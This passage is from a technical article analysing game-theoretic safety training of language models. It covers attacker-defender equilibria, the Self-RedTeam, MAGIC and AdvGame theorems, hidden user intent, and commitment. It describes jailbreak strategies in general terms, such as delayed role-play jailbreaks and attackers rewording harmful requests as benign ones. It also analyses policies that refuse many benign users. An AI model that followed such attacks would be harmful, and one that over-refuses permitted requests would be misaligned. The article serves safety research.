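In the worst case, the defender recommends the plunger half the time and the poisonous mixture the other half, and the pair of policies is still a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection also requires the defender to give its best reply to $p_2$, so the defender must recommend the plunger every time.

The limit of one half depends on the payoffs. If the defender's payoff is $R$ for a helpful answer and $-L$ for an unsafe one, the same calculation gives $u\le R/(R+L)$. With $R=1$ and $L=99$, at most 1% of the answers to $p_2$ can be unsafe. If every safe answer has a payoff of 0, whether or not it is helpful, no answers to $p_2$ can be unsafe, but the defender then has no incentive to be helpful.

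The payoffs in this example also misrepresent an attack. In the game, good answers cancel out unsafe ones, but a real attacker loses nothing by receiving a good answer. An attacker who sends $p_2$ ten times to the half-unsafe defender has about a 99.9% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. A developer could therefore deal with the problem by changing either the payoffs or the solution concept.

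If the defender gives the same reply to a prompt every time, then in a Nash equilibrium it can refuse $p_2$ or answer it well, but it can't answer it unsafely, because the attacker would then switch to $p_2$. For such a defender, subgame perfection adds helpfulness but no extra safety.

### Self-RedTeam's theorem

Liu and colleagues prove their safety theorem for a zero-sum game in which an unsafe response earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns between 0 and 1. They assume that a plain refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, earns 0. Their Theorem 1 is that, at a Nash equilibrium,

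$$r(x,\pi_D^*(x))\ge 0\qquad\text{for every prompt } x,$$

and they conclude that the response is safe. For the proof, they write the defender's average payoff as

$$V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A}\,[r(x,\pi_D(x))].$$

In this notation, suppose for contradiction that some prompt $x_0$ draws an unsafe response from $\pi_D^*$. An attacker could send $x_0$ every time, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so $V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\le -1$. But a defender $\pi_D^0$ that refuses everything has $V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^0)\ge 0$, so $\pi_D^*$ isn't a best response.

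The proof covers unused prompts because the attacker could have sent any of them.

The difficulty lies in the notation. Liu and colleagues define the game with a defender that samples its responses from a probability distribution, but in the theorem and proof $\pi_D(x)$ stands for one definite response. For a defender that always gives the same response to the same prompt, the proof is correct as written. For a defender that samples, the starting assumption has to change, because an unsafe response might come up only some of the time. One can replace −1 with any negative average, and the rest of the argument then works in the same way. What it establishes is

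$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]\ge 0\qquad\text{for every prompt } x.$$

The inequality requires only a non-negative average, so individual responses can still be unsafe. The half-unsafe defender in the two-prompt game satisfies it because its average is exactly 0 on both prompts.

### MAGIC's theorem

Wen and colleagues prove a safety guarantee that applies to each response individually. They define a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as safe if $r_D(x,y)\ge 0$, and assume that every prompt has a safe fallback response $y_{\text{ref}}$, such as a refusal. They then prove (Theorem 3.2) that in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, for every prompt, all responses in the support of the defender's policy, meaning those it gives with positive probability, are safe.

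To prove it, fix a prompt $x$ and let $V^*(x)$ be the highest average reward that any policy can earn on it.

1. The defender could always give the fallback, so $V^*(x)\ge r_D(x,y_{\text{ref}})\ge 0$.
2. Let $M(x)$ be the reward of the best single response to $x$. An average can't exceed the best of its parts, so $V^*(x)\le M(x)$. The defender could also give that best response every time, so $V^*(x)=M(x)$.
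3. Suppose the equilibrium defender sometimes gave a response worth less than $M(x)$. Its average would then fall below $M(x)$, and its policy on $x$ wouldn't be optimal.
4. Every response in the support therefore earns exactly $M(x)$, which is at least 0.

The second step needs a best response to exist. One always exists if there are finitely many responses, and Wen and colleagues note that a standard mathematical condition guarantees one if there are infinitely many.

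In the two-prompt game, the proof gives $M(p_1)=0$ and $M(p_2)=1$. Replies to $p_2$ that are unsafe half the time have an average payoff of 0 when 1 is available, so the third step of the proof excludes them.

### Which guarantee is stronger?

Wen and colleagues say their guarantee is stronger because Liu and colleagues' theorem ensures safety only on average. They are right for defenders that randomise, and the two-prompt game is an example. Both theorems cover every prompt, but Wen and colleagues' theorem also ensures that every sampled response to an unused prompt is safe.

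They are less accurate about where the difference comes from. They write in their appendix that the two players in Liu and colleagues' game move simultaneously. But in the objective they reproduce from that paper, the defender samples $y$ from $\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)$, a distribution that depends on the prompt.

Any sequential game has a normal form, which lists each player's complete policies and the payoffs they lead to, as if both players chose their policies at once. The normal form is enough to find the Nash equilibria. Selten's 1975 paper points out that it isn't enough to tell which of them are subgame perfect, because it leaves out which decisions follow which moves. Liu and colleagues describe a sequential game but apply a solution concept that ignores the order of moves.

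The proof of Theorem 3.2 also requires much less than an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues' definition has a condition for each player, but the proof doesn't use the attacker's condition, only the fallback and the defender's optimal choice after every prompt. The conclusion would hold even if the attacker wrote prompts at random or tried to help the defender.

This makes the result more general in one respect than Liu and colleagues' proof, which depends on the attacker wanting to minimize the defender's reward. The result holds whether or not the game is zero-sum, and it covers prompts from ordinary users as well as from every kind of attacker.

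However, the conclusion follows almost entirely from the premise. If a defender always picks the highest-scoring reply, and at least one available reply scores 0 or more, then the defender's reply scores 0 or more. This is true of any optimiser facing a list of questions, and showing it takes no game theory. Liu and colleagues assume less about the defender. Their proof only requires it to do at least as well as it would by refusing everything, and safety extends to the other prompts because the attacker can find any weak one.

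The difference appears when neither player is quite optimal. Suppose the attacker comes within $\varepsilon$ of the worst payoff it could inflict on the defender, and the defender does at most $\delta$ worse than it would by refusing everything. Adapting Liu and colleagues' argument to this case shows that the defender's average reward on its worst prompt is at least $-(\varepsilon+\delta)$. If training has missed the one prompt that always draws an unsafe answer, $\varepsilon$ may be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

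Suppose instead that the defender's average on a prompt $x$ is within $\delta$ of the best possible. If an unsafe response earns −1, it earns $M(x)+1$ less than the best response, so the share of unsafe responses to $x$ is at most $\delta/(M(x)+1)$. With $\delta=0.02$ and $M(x)=1$, the share is at most 1%. This bound applies only to prompts for which someone has established $\delta$, and training may never produce many of the unused prompts.

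Both theorems define the reward for a single prompt and response, not a whole conversation, so a reply counts as optimal if it scores well on its own turn. In the delayed jailbreak that Han and Zhu describe, a harmless-looking reply to a role-play prompt sets up a harmful reply later. In a game tree for the full conversation, a subgame-perfect defender would take the later turns into account, but a defender that satisfies the condition in Theorem 3.2 need not.

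### What a non-negative reward means

In Wen and colleagues' theorem, "safe" means that the reward isn't negative. Whether this matches the ordinary meaning of "safe" depends on how the judge's labels are converted into a reward. In MAGIC, the judge is Qwen3Guard, a classifier that labels responses as safe, unsafe or controversial. Wen and colleagues count controversial responses as unsafe. The defender gains 1.0 if its response is safe and loses 1.0 if it isn't. It gains another 0.5 if it was right to refuse or answer, and loses 0.5 if it was wrong. Adding the two terms gives the totals below.

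| Judge's labels for the response | Total if the seed is harmful | Total if the seed is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, refuses | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Safe, doesn't refuse | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Unsafe, doesn't refuse | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe, labelled a refusal | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Responses labelled safe all have positive totals and those labelled unsafe all have negative ones, so the threshold of 0 is correct for these weights. The fallback assumption also holds, because a safe refusal always totals at least 0.5. Both results require the safety term to be larger than the refusal term. If developers raised the refusal weight to 1.5 to discourage over-refusal, an unsafe answer to a benign request would total +0.5 and count as safe under the theorem's definition, while a safe refusal of the same request would total −0.5 and count as unsafe.

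The threshold is only as good as the labels. If Qwen3Guard wrongly rates a harmful answer as safe, that answer may earn the highest available reward, so an optimal defender may give it. The theorem still holds, because its conclusion is about the reward.

The totals also weaken the safety case for preferring subgame perfection. In the two-prompt game, a Nash equilibrium can include unsafe answers because the best available reply earns more on $p_2$ than on $p_1$, so the defender can give up some reward on $p_2$ and still be at equilibrium. Under MAGIC's reward, the best reply to either kind of seed earns 1.5. Suppose every prompt has such a reply and shows which kind of seed it came from. Leaving aside the attacker's format bonus, the value of the game is then 1.5. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender must average at least 1.5 on every prompt, since the attacker would otherwise switch to a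 prompt where the defender averages less. Because 1.5 is also the maximum, every response the defender gives must be a best one. Nash equilibrium then provides the same guarantee for each response as subgame perfection. This also holds for Self-RedTeam's safety and refusal rewards, which have the same structure.

A single misjudged prompt can end this agreement, though. Suppose the judge labels every substantive answer to one benign medical question as controversial. The best reply to that question is then a refusal worth 0.5, and the value of the whole game falls to 0.5. An equilibrium attacker sends only that question, or others like it, and Nash equilibrium requires the defender to average only 0.5 or more on every other prompt. On an unused harmful prompt, a defender that mixes safe refusals (+1.5) with a fraction $u$ of unsafe answers (−1.5) would average $1.5-3u$, so up to a third of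 its answers could be unsafe. On an unused benign prompt, where an unsafe answer is penalized less, up to half could be. Subgame perfection doesn't loosen in this way, because its requirement for each prompt depends only on the replies available to that prompt.

It also isn't safe to assume that a prompt shows which kind of seed it came from. Wen and colleagues score refusals according to the seed, which the defender never sees, so identical prompts could require different replies. Liu and colleagues avoid this by having the judge classify the rewritten prompt itself.

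### Extra rewards and Self-RedTeam's reply

Liu and colleagues treat their format and faithfulness rewards as limits on the players' policies, and they explain in an appendix how the theorem is meant to apply within those limits. Let $\mathcal{C}_A$ be the set of attacker policies that follow the format and can still produce benign prompts. Let $\mathcal{C}_D$ be the set of defender policies that follow the format and don't refuse benign queries. In the constrained game, each player must choose a policy from its own set, and the payoff is still zero-sum.

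The soft penalties used in training penalise each player by $\lambda$ times the extent to which it breaks these limits. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the penalised game becomes the constrained one. For a large but finite $\lambda$, Liu and colleagues cite a standard result on penalty methods that bounds the distance between the solution and the constrained equilibrium. They don't calculate that distance for the weights they use. As evidence that the penalties are strong enough, they cite benchmark improvements and a defender that gives harmless responses nearly 100% of the time late in training. That percentage covers prompts that came up in training, so it can't rule out unsafe responses to other prompts.

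Liu and colleagues write that the guarantee applies "verbatim" to the constrained game, but two steps of the original proof fail there. The first compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which $\mathcal{C}_D$ excludes for refusing benign queries. The second uses an attacker that sends the same prompt every time. If that prompt is harmful, $\mathcal{C}_A$ excludes the attacker because it can't produce benign prompts.

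Both steps can be repaired. The attacker can keep its benign prompts and replace every harmful one with the prompt that draws an unsafe response. If this doesn't improve its payoff, its harmful prompts must already have drawn unsafe responses every time. The defender could then gain by refusing the harmful prompts and leaving its replies to benign ones unchanged, which gives the contradiction. If the prompt that draws the unsafe response is benign, the defender isn't allowed to refuse it, so the proof must also assume that every benign prompt has a safe answer other than a refusal.

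Wen and colleagues don't need a reply of this kind, because their proof involves only the defender's reward, and that reward has no format term in MAGIC. They left the term out because they found that requiring the format reduced the defender's general capability.

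## What changes when the defender cannot see the attacker's intent?

Subgame perfection requires the defender to give its best reply to every prompt, but for some prompts the best reply depends on who is asking. A parent and a poisoner might both ask, in the same words, which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The same answer could help the parent prevent an accident or help the poisoner harm someone.

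A game tree can represent the defender's uncertainty about intent with an opening move by "Nature", a player that stands for chance and has no aims. Nature decides whether the user is benign or an attacker, and only the user learns the result. Game theorists call this the Harsanyi transformation, after John Harsanyi. If both kinds of user then send the same request, the defender can't tell its two decision points apart, so they belong to one information set.

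As in the hidden-purpose game, the only subgame is then the whole game, so requiring subgame perfection does not rule out any Nash equilibria.

Han and Zhu assume perfect information, and the other player in their model is always an attacker, so their defender can block everything without penalty. If some users were benign, the defender would be penalized for blocking them.

### The dual-use request game

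Suppose 70% of users are benign and always send a request $x$. The other 30% are attackers, who either send $x$ or do something else, such as searching for the information elsewhere. The defender sees only $x$ and chooses whether to answer.

| What happens | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A benign user gets an answer | +1 | – |
| An attacker gets an answer | −4 | 1 |
| Either kind of user gets a refusal | 0 | 0 |
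| An attacker takes the alternative | 0 | 0.3 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always answers, every attacker sends $x$, and the defender averages $0.7-0.3\times 4=-0.5$, so it would rather refuse. If it always refuses, every attacker takes the alternative and the remaining requests all come from benign users, so the defender would rather answer.

In equilibrium, both sides must therefore randomise, and each will do so only if its two options are worth the same. Let $a$ be the probability that the defender answers and $s$ the probability that an attacker sends $x$. An attacker who sends $x$ gets $a$ on average and otherwise gets 0.3, so $a=0.3$. Answering is worth as much as refusing to the defender when

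$$0.7\times 1-0.3\,s\times 4=0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\tfrac{7}{12}.$$

This is the only Nash equilibrium, and the defender's payoff is 0. Out of 10,000 users, 7,000 are benign, and 2,100 of those benign users get an answer. Of the 3,000 attackers, 1,750 send the request and 525 get an answer. The 525 harmful answers reduce the defender's payoff by 2,100, which cancels out its gain from helping benign users. The defender would do equally well by refusing everyone, but it would do better if it could commit to an answering rate in advance.

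The defender is indifferent between answering and refusing because of its belief about who sends $x$. Of the 8,750 people who send $x$, 1,750 (20%) are attackers, so an answer is worth $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 4=0$. The defender should answer if it believes the share of attackers is below 20% and refuse if it believes the share is higher.

Against an equilibrium attacker, the defender gets the same reward however often it answers. The equilibrium rate is 30% only because a higher rate would bring in more attackers and a lower one would drive them away. A defender that trains against a fixed equilibrium attacker would therefore have no incentive to stay at 30%.

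The equilibrium also depends on how common attackers are. If they make up more than 20% of users, the defender answers 30% of the time whatever their exact share, and only the attackers' behaviour changes with their number. Below 20%, answering is worthwhile even when every attacker sends $x$, so the defender always answers. This matters for training because developers choose the mix of harmful and benign seeds. Wen and colleagues use 15,000 of each. In the dual-use game, an equilibrium defender for an even mix answers 30% of the time. If only 1% of real users were attackers, its average payoff would be less than 0.3 per user, compared with 0.95 for a defender that always answered.

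Attackers' ability to go elsewhere also matters, and some models of hidden intent leave it out. *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (Huang, Meng and Jia, 2025) models a language-model service whose operators can't tell benign users from malicious ones. Running a detector on every prompt would slow the service down, so the operators estimate how many malicious prompts to expect, update their beliefs as evidence comes in, and decide which prompts to check. In a test on a working system, this approach reduced average latency per token by about 16% compared with a baseline.

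However, Huang and colleagues assume that malicious users send harmful and harmless prompts at random. These users choose which server to target, but not whether to attack. The operators therefore estimate a rate that their policy doesn't affect. In the dual-use game, the share of attackers among people who send $x$ would rise as soon as the defender became more generous.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

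When a player can't see everything that matters, a solution concept has to specify the player's beliefs as well as its policy. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) calls the combination of policies and beliefs an "assessment". A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an assessment in which each player acts optimally at every information set given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

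For a single exchange, let $t$ be the user's type (benign or attacker), $p(t)$ its share of users, $\pi_t(x)$ the probability that a user of this type sends $x$, and $\mu(t\mid x)$ the defender's belief about the type after seeing $x$. The defender's policy must satisfy

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\;\sum_t \mu(t\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r_D(t,x,y)]\qquad\text{for every prompt } x,$$

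and, for every prompt that someone sends with positive probability,

$$\mu(t\mid x)=\frac{p(t)\,\pi_t(x)}{\sum_{t'}p(t')\,\pi_{t'}(x)}.$$

Users who can choose what to send must also make a best response. The first condition is like the one for subgame perfection, except that the reward is now averaged over the people who might have sent the prompt.

In the dual-use game, this concept selects the same equilibrium as Nash. Benign users always send $x$, so Bayes' rule fixes the defender's belief after seeing $x$, and a Nash equilibrium already requires the defender's best reply to any prompt that users send. The two concepts can differ only on prompts that no user of either type sends.

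A change to the account-closing example, in which an empty threat keeps the attacker away, shows how subgame perfection and perfect Bayesian equilibrium can differ. Suppose the attacker can now send the probe by hand or with a script, and the provider sees the same text either way. The provider's two decision points then share an information set, so no subgame starts at either one and subgame perfection no longer rules out the threat. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium still does, because the provider does better by answering than by closing the account, whatever it believes about how the attacker sent the probe.

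Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out much less when the receiver's best reply depends on its belief about the sender. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the standard signalling game, in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver who sees only the message responds. If no type of sender uses a message, that message is off the equilibrium path, and Bayes' rule cannot produce a belief about which type sent it, because the calculation would divide zero by zero.

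Suppose the dual-use request has a second wording, $z$, which either kind of user could send, and that benign users also want an answer. In one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, nobody sends $z$ because the defender would refuse it, believing that any sender is an attacker. Benign users keep to $x$, which gets them an answer 30% of the time, so no evidence ever contradicts that belief. The defender could treat every unfamiliar wording this way. Real users do phrase requests in unfamiliar ways, and the defender would refuse them while still playing optimally under the solution concept.

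Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed, puts a stricter condition on beliefs. If every player made every possible move with at least a tiny probability, Bayes' rule would determine beliefs everywhere. The equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of such beliefs as the probabilities of mistaken moves shrink to zero. Refusing $z$ still meets this condition if attackers send $z$ by mistake far more often than benign users do.

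Konicki and colleagues consider the Kreps–Wilson condition unintuitive and hard to verify, and use a weaker one that Giacomo Bonanno introduced in 2011. It requires a single ranking of all the game's histories by plausibility. In each information set, a player's belief must give positive probability to the most plausible histories in that set and to no others. They adapt counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for finding equilibria, to this definition and prove that the adapted version converges in two-player zero-sum games. In tests on general-sum card games with payoffs of around 10, the most a player could gain by changing a single decision averaged about 0.01.

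Konicki and colleagues also tested whether the extra conditions help in practice. Their procedure builds a small model of a large game by repeatedly solving the model, training new policies against the solution, and adding them to the model. In a card game, solving for perfect Bayesian equilibrium mostly produced better models than solving for plain Nash equilibrium, but the comparison used only five trials per setting. In a bargaining game, with 25 trials, neither was clearly better. They suggest that perfect Bayesian equilibrium helped less in bargaining because players often reveal their private information early. If they are right, beliefs about intent should matter more in long conversations where the user's purpose stays unclear.

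### AdvGame's claim of a unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues claim that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. In their notation, an attacker $\rho$ turns a seed $s$ of class $c$ (harmful or benign) into a prompt $x$, and a defender $\pi$ answers $x$. Each player maximises its reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

They observe that the defender's problem separates into one problem per prompt and conclude that it doesn't depend on the attacker. The penalty gives each of these problems only one solution if the defender can freely set its probabilities for each prompt. Once the defender's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem also has only one solution, so there is only one equilibrium.

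The difficulty is in the defender's solution, which they write as

$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This policy can respond differently to the same prompt depending on the seed, but the deployed defender sees only the prompt. Paulus and colleagues note in their appendix that "the optimal behavior of the Defender requires knowledge of the original seed", and that the trained model has to infer what it needs from $x$.

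The right inference depends on the attacker, because a prompt is stronger evidence of a harmful seed if the attacker often rewrites harmful seeds that way. Let $\mu_\rho(c,s\mid x)$ be the belief that Bayes' rule gives when the attacker uses $\rho$. The best response for a defender that sees only $x$ is

$$\pi_\rho(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{c,s}\mu_\rho(c,s\mid x)\,R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)\Big).$$

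The problem still separates by prompt, and it still has one solution for any given attacker, but the solution now changes with the attacker.

The change can be large. With the payoffs of the dual-use game, a reference model that answers half the time, and $\beta=0.1$ (the value used in AdvGame), the defender's best response is to answer 76% of the time if half of the attackers send $x$, and 18% of the time if 70% of them do. In both cases, a defender that could see the user's type would answer almost every benign user and almost no attackers.

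This breaks the proof, but its conclusion may still be true. The dual-use game has a single equilibrium even though each side's best response depends on the other's policy. Proving the same for AdvGame would require showing that only one pair of policies are best responses to each other.

The original argument still works if the prompt reveals everything about the seed that affects which reply is best, because the defender then has the same belief whatever the attacker's policy. A request to write a program that deletes government files arguably reveals enough by itself. AdvGame's judge also rejects rewrites that change the seed's meaning, which should keep many harmful prompts distinguishable from benign ones.

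A harmful seed about making poisonous gas and a benign seed about avoiding it could both become the same question about cleaning products without losing their meaning. The attacker's reward encourages this overlap because it pays the attacker when the defender mistakes one class for the other. The uniqueness argument therefore applies less as the attacker improves.

Overlapping prompts also cause a problem for AdvGame's main training loss, which is based on comparisons between pairs of responses. Under the loss's assumptions, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is lower by 4 wins about 2%. When 20% of the senders are attackers, answering and refusing have the same average reward in the dual-use game. But answering beats refusing in $0.8\times 0.73+0.2\times 0.02$, or about 59%, of comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$ and the same reference model,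 a defender that minimised this loss would answer 97% of the time, whereas the best response is to answer 50% of the time. The loss underweights rare, severe harm because a response's probability of losing a comparison can't exceed 100%, however bad the response is.

### Making the payoff depend less on intent

Hidden intent matters less if the defender's reward for safety depends only on what the answer contains. Wen and colleagues' formal model has no seed, so each prompt starts its own subgame. Adding the seed would turn each prompt into an information set, and the defender would need a belief about which class the seed came from.

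Under MAGIC's reward weights, the safety guarantee still holds when the defender cannot see the attacker's intent. A safe refusal earns at least 0.5 whether the seed is harmful or benign, and an unsafe answer earns at most −0.5, so an unsafe answer is never optimal, whatever the defender believes about the seed. That belief only affects whether the defender should refuse or give a safe, helpful answer. With these weights, it should refuse if the seed is more likely to be harmful than benign.

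*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes a similar shift, from judging the intent behind a prompt to judging the safety of the output. The method penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help that stays within safety limits, including partial answers that leave out actionable detail. GPT-5, which was trained this way, was more helpful than OpenAI's earlier model o3 and safer on dual-use prompts, and its remaining failures were less severe.

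Allowing partial answers can help the defender in the dual-use game. Suppose a partial answer is worth 0.5 to the defender when it goes to a benign user, and nothing to either side when it goes to an attacker. The defender then never needs to refuse, because a partial answer is always at least as good as a refusal. In the new equilibrium, it gives a full answer 30% of the time and a partial one 70% of the time. The share of attackers who send $x$ falls from 7/12 to 7/24, and the defender's payoff rises from 0 to 0.35. The gain would be smaller if attackers could use the partial answer.

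*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether models adjust their help when the same task appears with benign, dual-use or malicious intent. Models that looked safe on average often behaved inconsistently across these versions. Some changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase, and others gave unsafe answers in abstract form. The paper recommends full help for benign prompts, limited help for dual-use prompts, and refusal or redirection for malicious ones.

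This standard is sensible for users who are open about their purpose, but an attacker can read the benign version of a prompt and send that instead. If the attacker loses nothing by doing so, a stated purpose is weak evidence of the real one. A model could then score perfectly on matched prompts while giving full help to every attacker who lies.

### A hidden system state

Cyber defenders face a related problem when they know that an attacker exists but can't tell whether the attack has succeeded. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) studies a defender who can reimage a system (restore it to its original configuration), which removes any intruder but disrupts the service. The attacker probes the system to gain control, and the defender detects only some of the probes.

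Whoever controls the system gets a payoff of 1 per time step, and reimaging subtracts $C_D$ from the defender's payoff. Let $b$ be the probability the defender assigns to the attacker being in control. If only the current step mattered, reimaging would give the defender $1-C_D$ and leaving the system alone would give $1-b$ on average, so the defender should reimage when $b>C_D$. The full game also counts future steps, but Datar and Dujardin argue that the defender's best response to any fixed attacker policy is still to reimage once $b$ passes some threshold.

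The defender's belief that the attacker controls the system rises with each probe it detects. Suppose each probe succeeds 30% of the time and the defender has just reimaged the system. One detected probe raises the belief to 0.3, and a second raises it to $0.3+0.7\times 0.3=0.51$. With a threshold of 0.4, the defender would reimage after the second probe. The attacker in this model knows who controls the system and what the defender believes. It stops probing when the defender's belief is high, since the defender is then likely to wipe out any progress.

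In simulations, the defender's threshold rose with the cost of reimaging, so it tolerated more suspicion before acting. The attacker's response depended on the cost of a probe. At a probe cost of 0.01, the attacker's threshold for stopping stayed the same regardless of the reimaging cost. At 0.05, the attacker never probed when the reimaging cost was very low, but became more willing to probe as that cost rose. At 0.1, it did not probe over a wider range of reimaging costs.

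Datar and Dujardin call their solution a Nash equilibrium, but their equations require the defender to take the best action at every belief, including beliefs that never arise in play. That is close to what perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires.

A language-model provider could use a similar rule for accounts, adding up suspicion over many prompts and suspending an account once the total passes a threshold. This would use more evidence than judging each prompt separately. Reimaging returns a system to a known safe state, but after a suspension the attacker can open another account, and the provider starts again with no evidence about who is using the new one.

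## When should the defender be modelled as committing first?

In the dual-use request game, benign users and attackers send the same request, and attackers have an alternative worth 0.3 to them. The defender earns 0 in the only Nash equilibrium. It could earn 0.203 by answering 29% of requests if attackers know this rate before they decide whether to send one and the defender can't raise it afterwards. A model in which the defender leads assumes both conditions, and real defenders often don't meet them.

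### Two levels of optimisation

Let $u_D$ and $u_A$ be the expected payoffs of the defender and the attacker. For each policy $\pi_D$ that the defender might commit to, the attacker has a set of best responses:

$$BR(\pi_D)=\arg\max_{\pi_A}\,u_A(\pi_A,\pi_D).$$

The defender chooses its policy knowing that the attacker will respond from this set. Mathematicians call this a bilevel optimisation problem, because the solution to one problem is a constraint on another. If the attacker has several equally good responses, the defender's payoff may depend on which one it picks, so the definition needs a rule for ties. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, ties go the leader's way, and the defender solves

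$$\max_{\pi_D}\;\max_{\pi_A\in BR(\pi_D)}\;u_D(\pi_A,\pi_D).$$

In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, ties go against the leader, so the inner maximum becomes a minimum:

$$\max_{\pi_D}\;\min_{\pi_A\in BR(\pi_D)}\;u_D(\pi_A,\pi_D).$$

Brückner and Scheffer's spam filter uses the weak rule.

*Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* (Farina, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general definition of Stackelberg equilibrium. A follower response function selects one best response to each leader policy. A pair of policies is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the leader's policy is optimal under at least one such function. The strong and weak rules are the two extremes. A finite game always has a strong equilibrium but may not have a weak one.

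The strong rule assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the response the defender prefers. The usual justification is that the defender can often make that response the attacker's only best one by changing its policy slightly. The defender then loses very little and no longer needs the assumption, which may otherwise look naive for security.

### Why commitment doesn't hurt a leader who can randomise

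If ties go its way, a leader who can commit to a mixed policy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. To prove this, take any Nash equilibrium $(\pi_A^N,\pi_D^N)$ and suppose the defender commits to $\pi_D^N$. The attacker's equilibrium policy is a best response to it, so $\pi_A^N$ belongs to $BR(\pi_D^N)$. Therefore

$$\max_{\pi_A\in BR(\pi_D^N)}u_D(\pi_A,\pi_D^N)\;\ge\;u_D(\pi_A^N,\pi_D^N),$$

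and the defender's best commitment must be at least as good as this one.

The leader has to be able to randomise because its equilibrium policy may be mixed. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. Committing to rock and telling the opponent is a bad idea, but committing to play each action a third of the time does the leader no harm.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, extend the comparison to other ways of breaking ties. They show that the payoffs a leader can get form an interval, which in most games is a single number. As a set, these payoffs are at least as good for the leader as its payoffs in Nash equilibria and in correlated equilibria, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*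 (2010), they warn that most of these conclusions fail with three or more players. A provider whose attackers compete for the same target, or sell each other what they find, therefore can't assume that leading is an advantage.

The advantage of committing first also comes from randomisation. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in non-degenerate two-player games (roughly, those without accidental ties), if the leader's optimal commitment is a fixed action, that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. So if commitment earns the leader more than every Nash equilibrium does, the leader must be randomising.

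### Solving the dual-use request game with commitment

Let the defender commit to answering a share $a$ of requests. Attackers stay away if $a<0.3$ and all send the request if $a>0.3$. The defender's average payoff per user is

$$u_D(a)=\begin{cases}0.7a & \text{if } a<0.3,\\[2pt] 0.7a-0.3\times 4a=-0.5a & \text{if } a>0.3.\end{cases}$$

At exactly 0.3, attackers are indifferent between staying away and coming. The defender earns $0.7\times 0.3=0.21$ if they stay away and $-0.5\times 0.3=-0.15$ if they all come. The table shows what happens to 10,000 users, of whom 7,000 are benign.

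| Defender's policy | What attackers do | Benign users answered | Attackers answered | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 25% | Stay away | 1,750 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Answer 29% | Stay away | 2,030 | 0 | 0.203 |
| Answer 30%, ties go the defender's way | Stay away | 2,100 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Answer 30%, Nash equilibrium | 7/12 send the request | 2,100 | 525 | 0 |
| Answer 30%, ties go against the defender | All send the request | 2,100 | 900 | −0.15 |
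| Answer 31% | All send the request | 2,170 | 930 | −0.155 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender answers 30% of requests and earns 0.21. It answers at the same rate in the Nash equilibrium, so the whole gain from commitment comes from the attackers behaving differently. Without commitment, some attackers must send the request in equilibrium, because the defender would otherwise switch to answering everyone. A committed defender can't make that switch, so the attackers can all refrain from sending the request.

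No weak Stackelberg equilibrium exists because the defender has no best policy. The defender can get a payoff arbitrarily close to 0.21 by approaching 30% from below, but the payoff drops to −0.15 at 30%.

Because of this drop, a sensible defender would stay a little under 30%. Each percentage point below that lowers its payoff by 0.007 per user, while going slightly over lowers it by about 0.36. The defender also has to estimate the value of the attackers' alternative. Suppose it thinks this value is equally likely to be 0.28 or 0.32. Answering just under 28% earns about 0.196 in either case. Answering just under 32% earns 0.224 if the value is 0.32 but −0.16 if it is 0.28, for an average of 0.032. A margin also helps if attackers know the rate only roughly. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that when the best commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff jumps at the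 boundary, as here, the leader gets the ideal payoff only if the follower observes the leader's policy perfectly.

### The pressure to relax a policy that works

When a defender answers 29% of requests, no attackers come, and it refuses 4,970 of the 7,000 benign users. The defender knows that everyone who sends the request is benign, so by the reasoning behind perfect Bayesian equilibrium, it should answer them all, which would raise its payoff from 0.203 to 0.7.

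If attackers expect the defender to relax its policy, they send the request too, and the defender has to tighten the policy again. So committing to the Stackelberg policy in advance is optimal, but the policy is not optimal when the defender uses it.

The account-closing rule is easier on the provider, which never has to close an account once the attacker stays away. In the dual-use game, the provider has to turn away real customers every day. Anyone reviewing the logs would find thousands of refused benign requests and no attacks, and could reasonably propose dropping the restriction, because the logs can't show how many attackers would have come without it.

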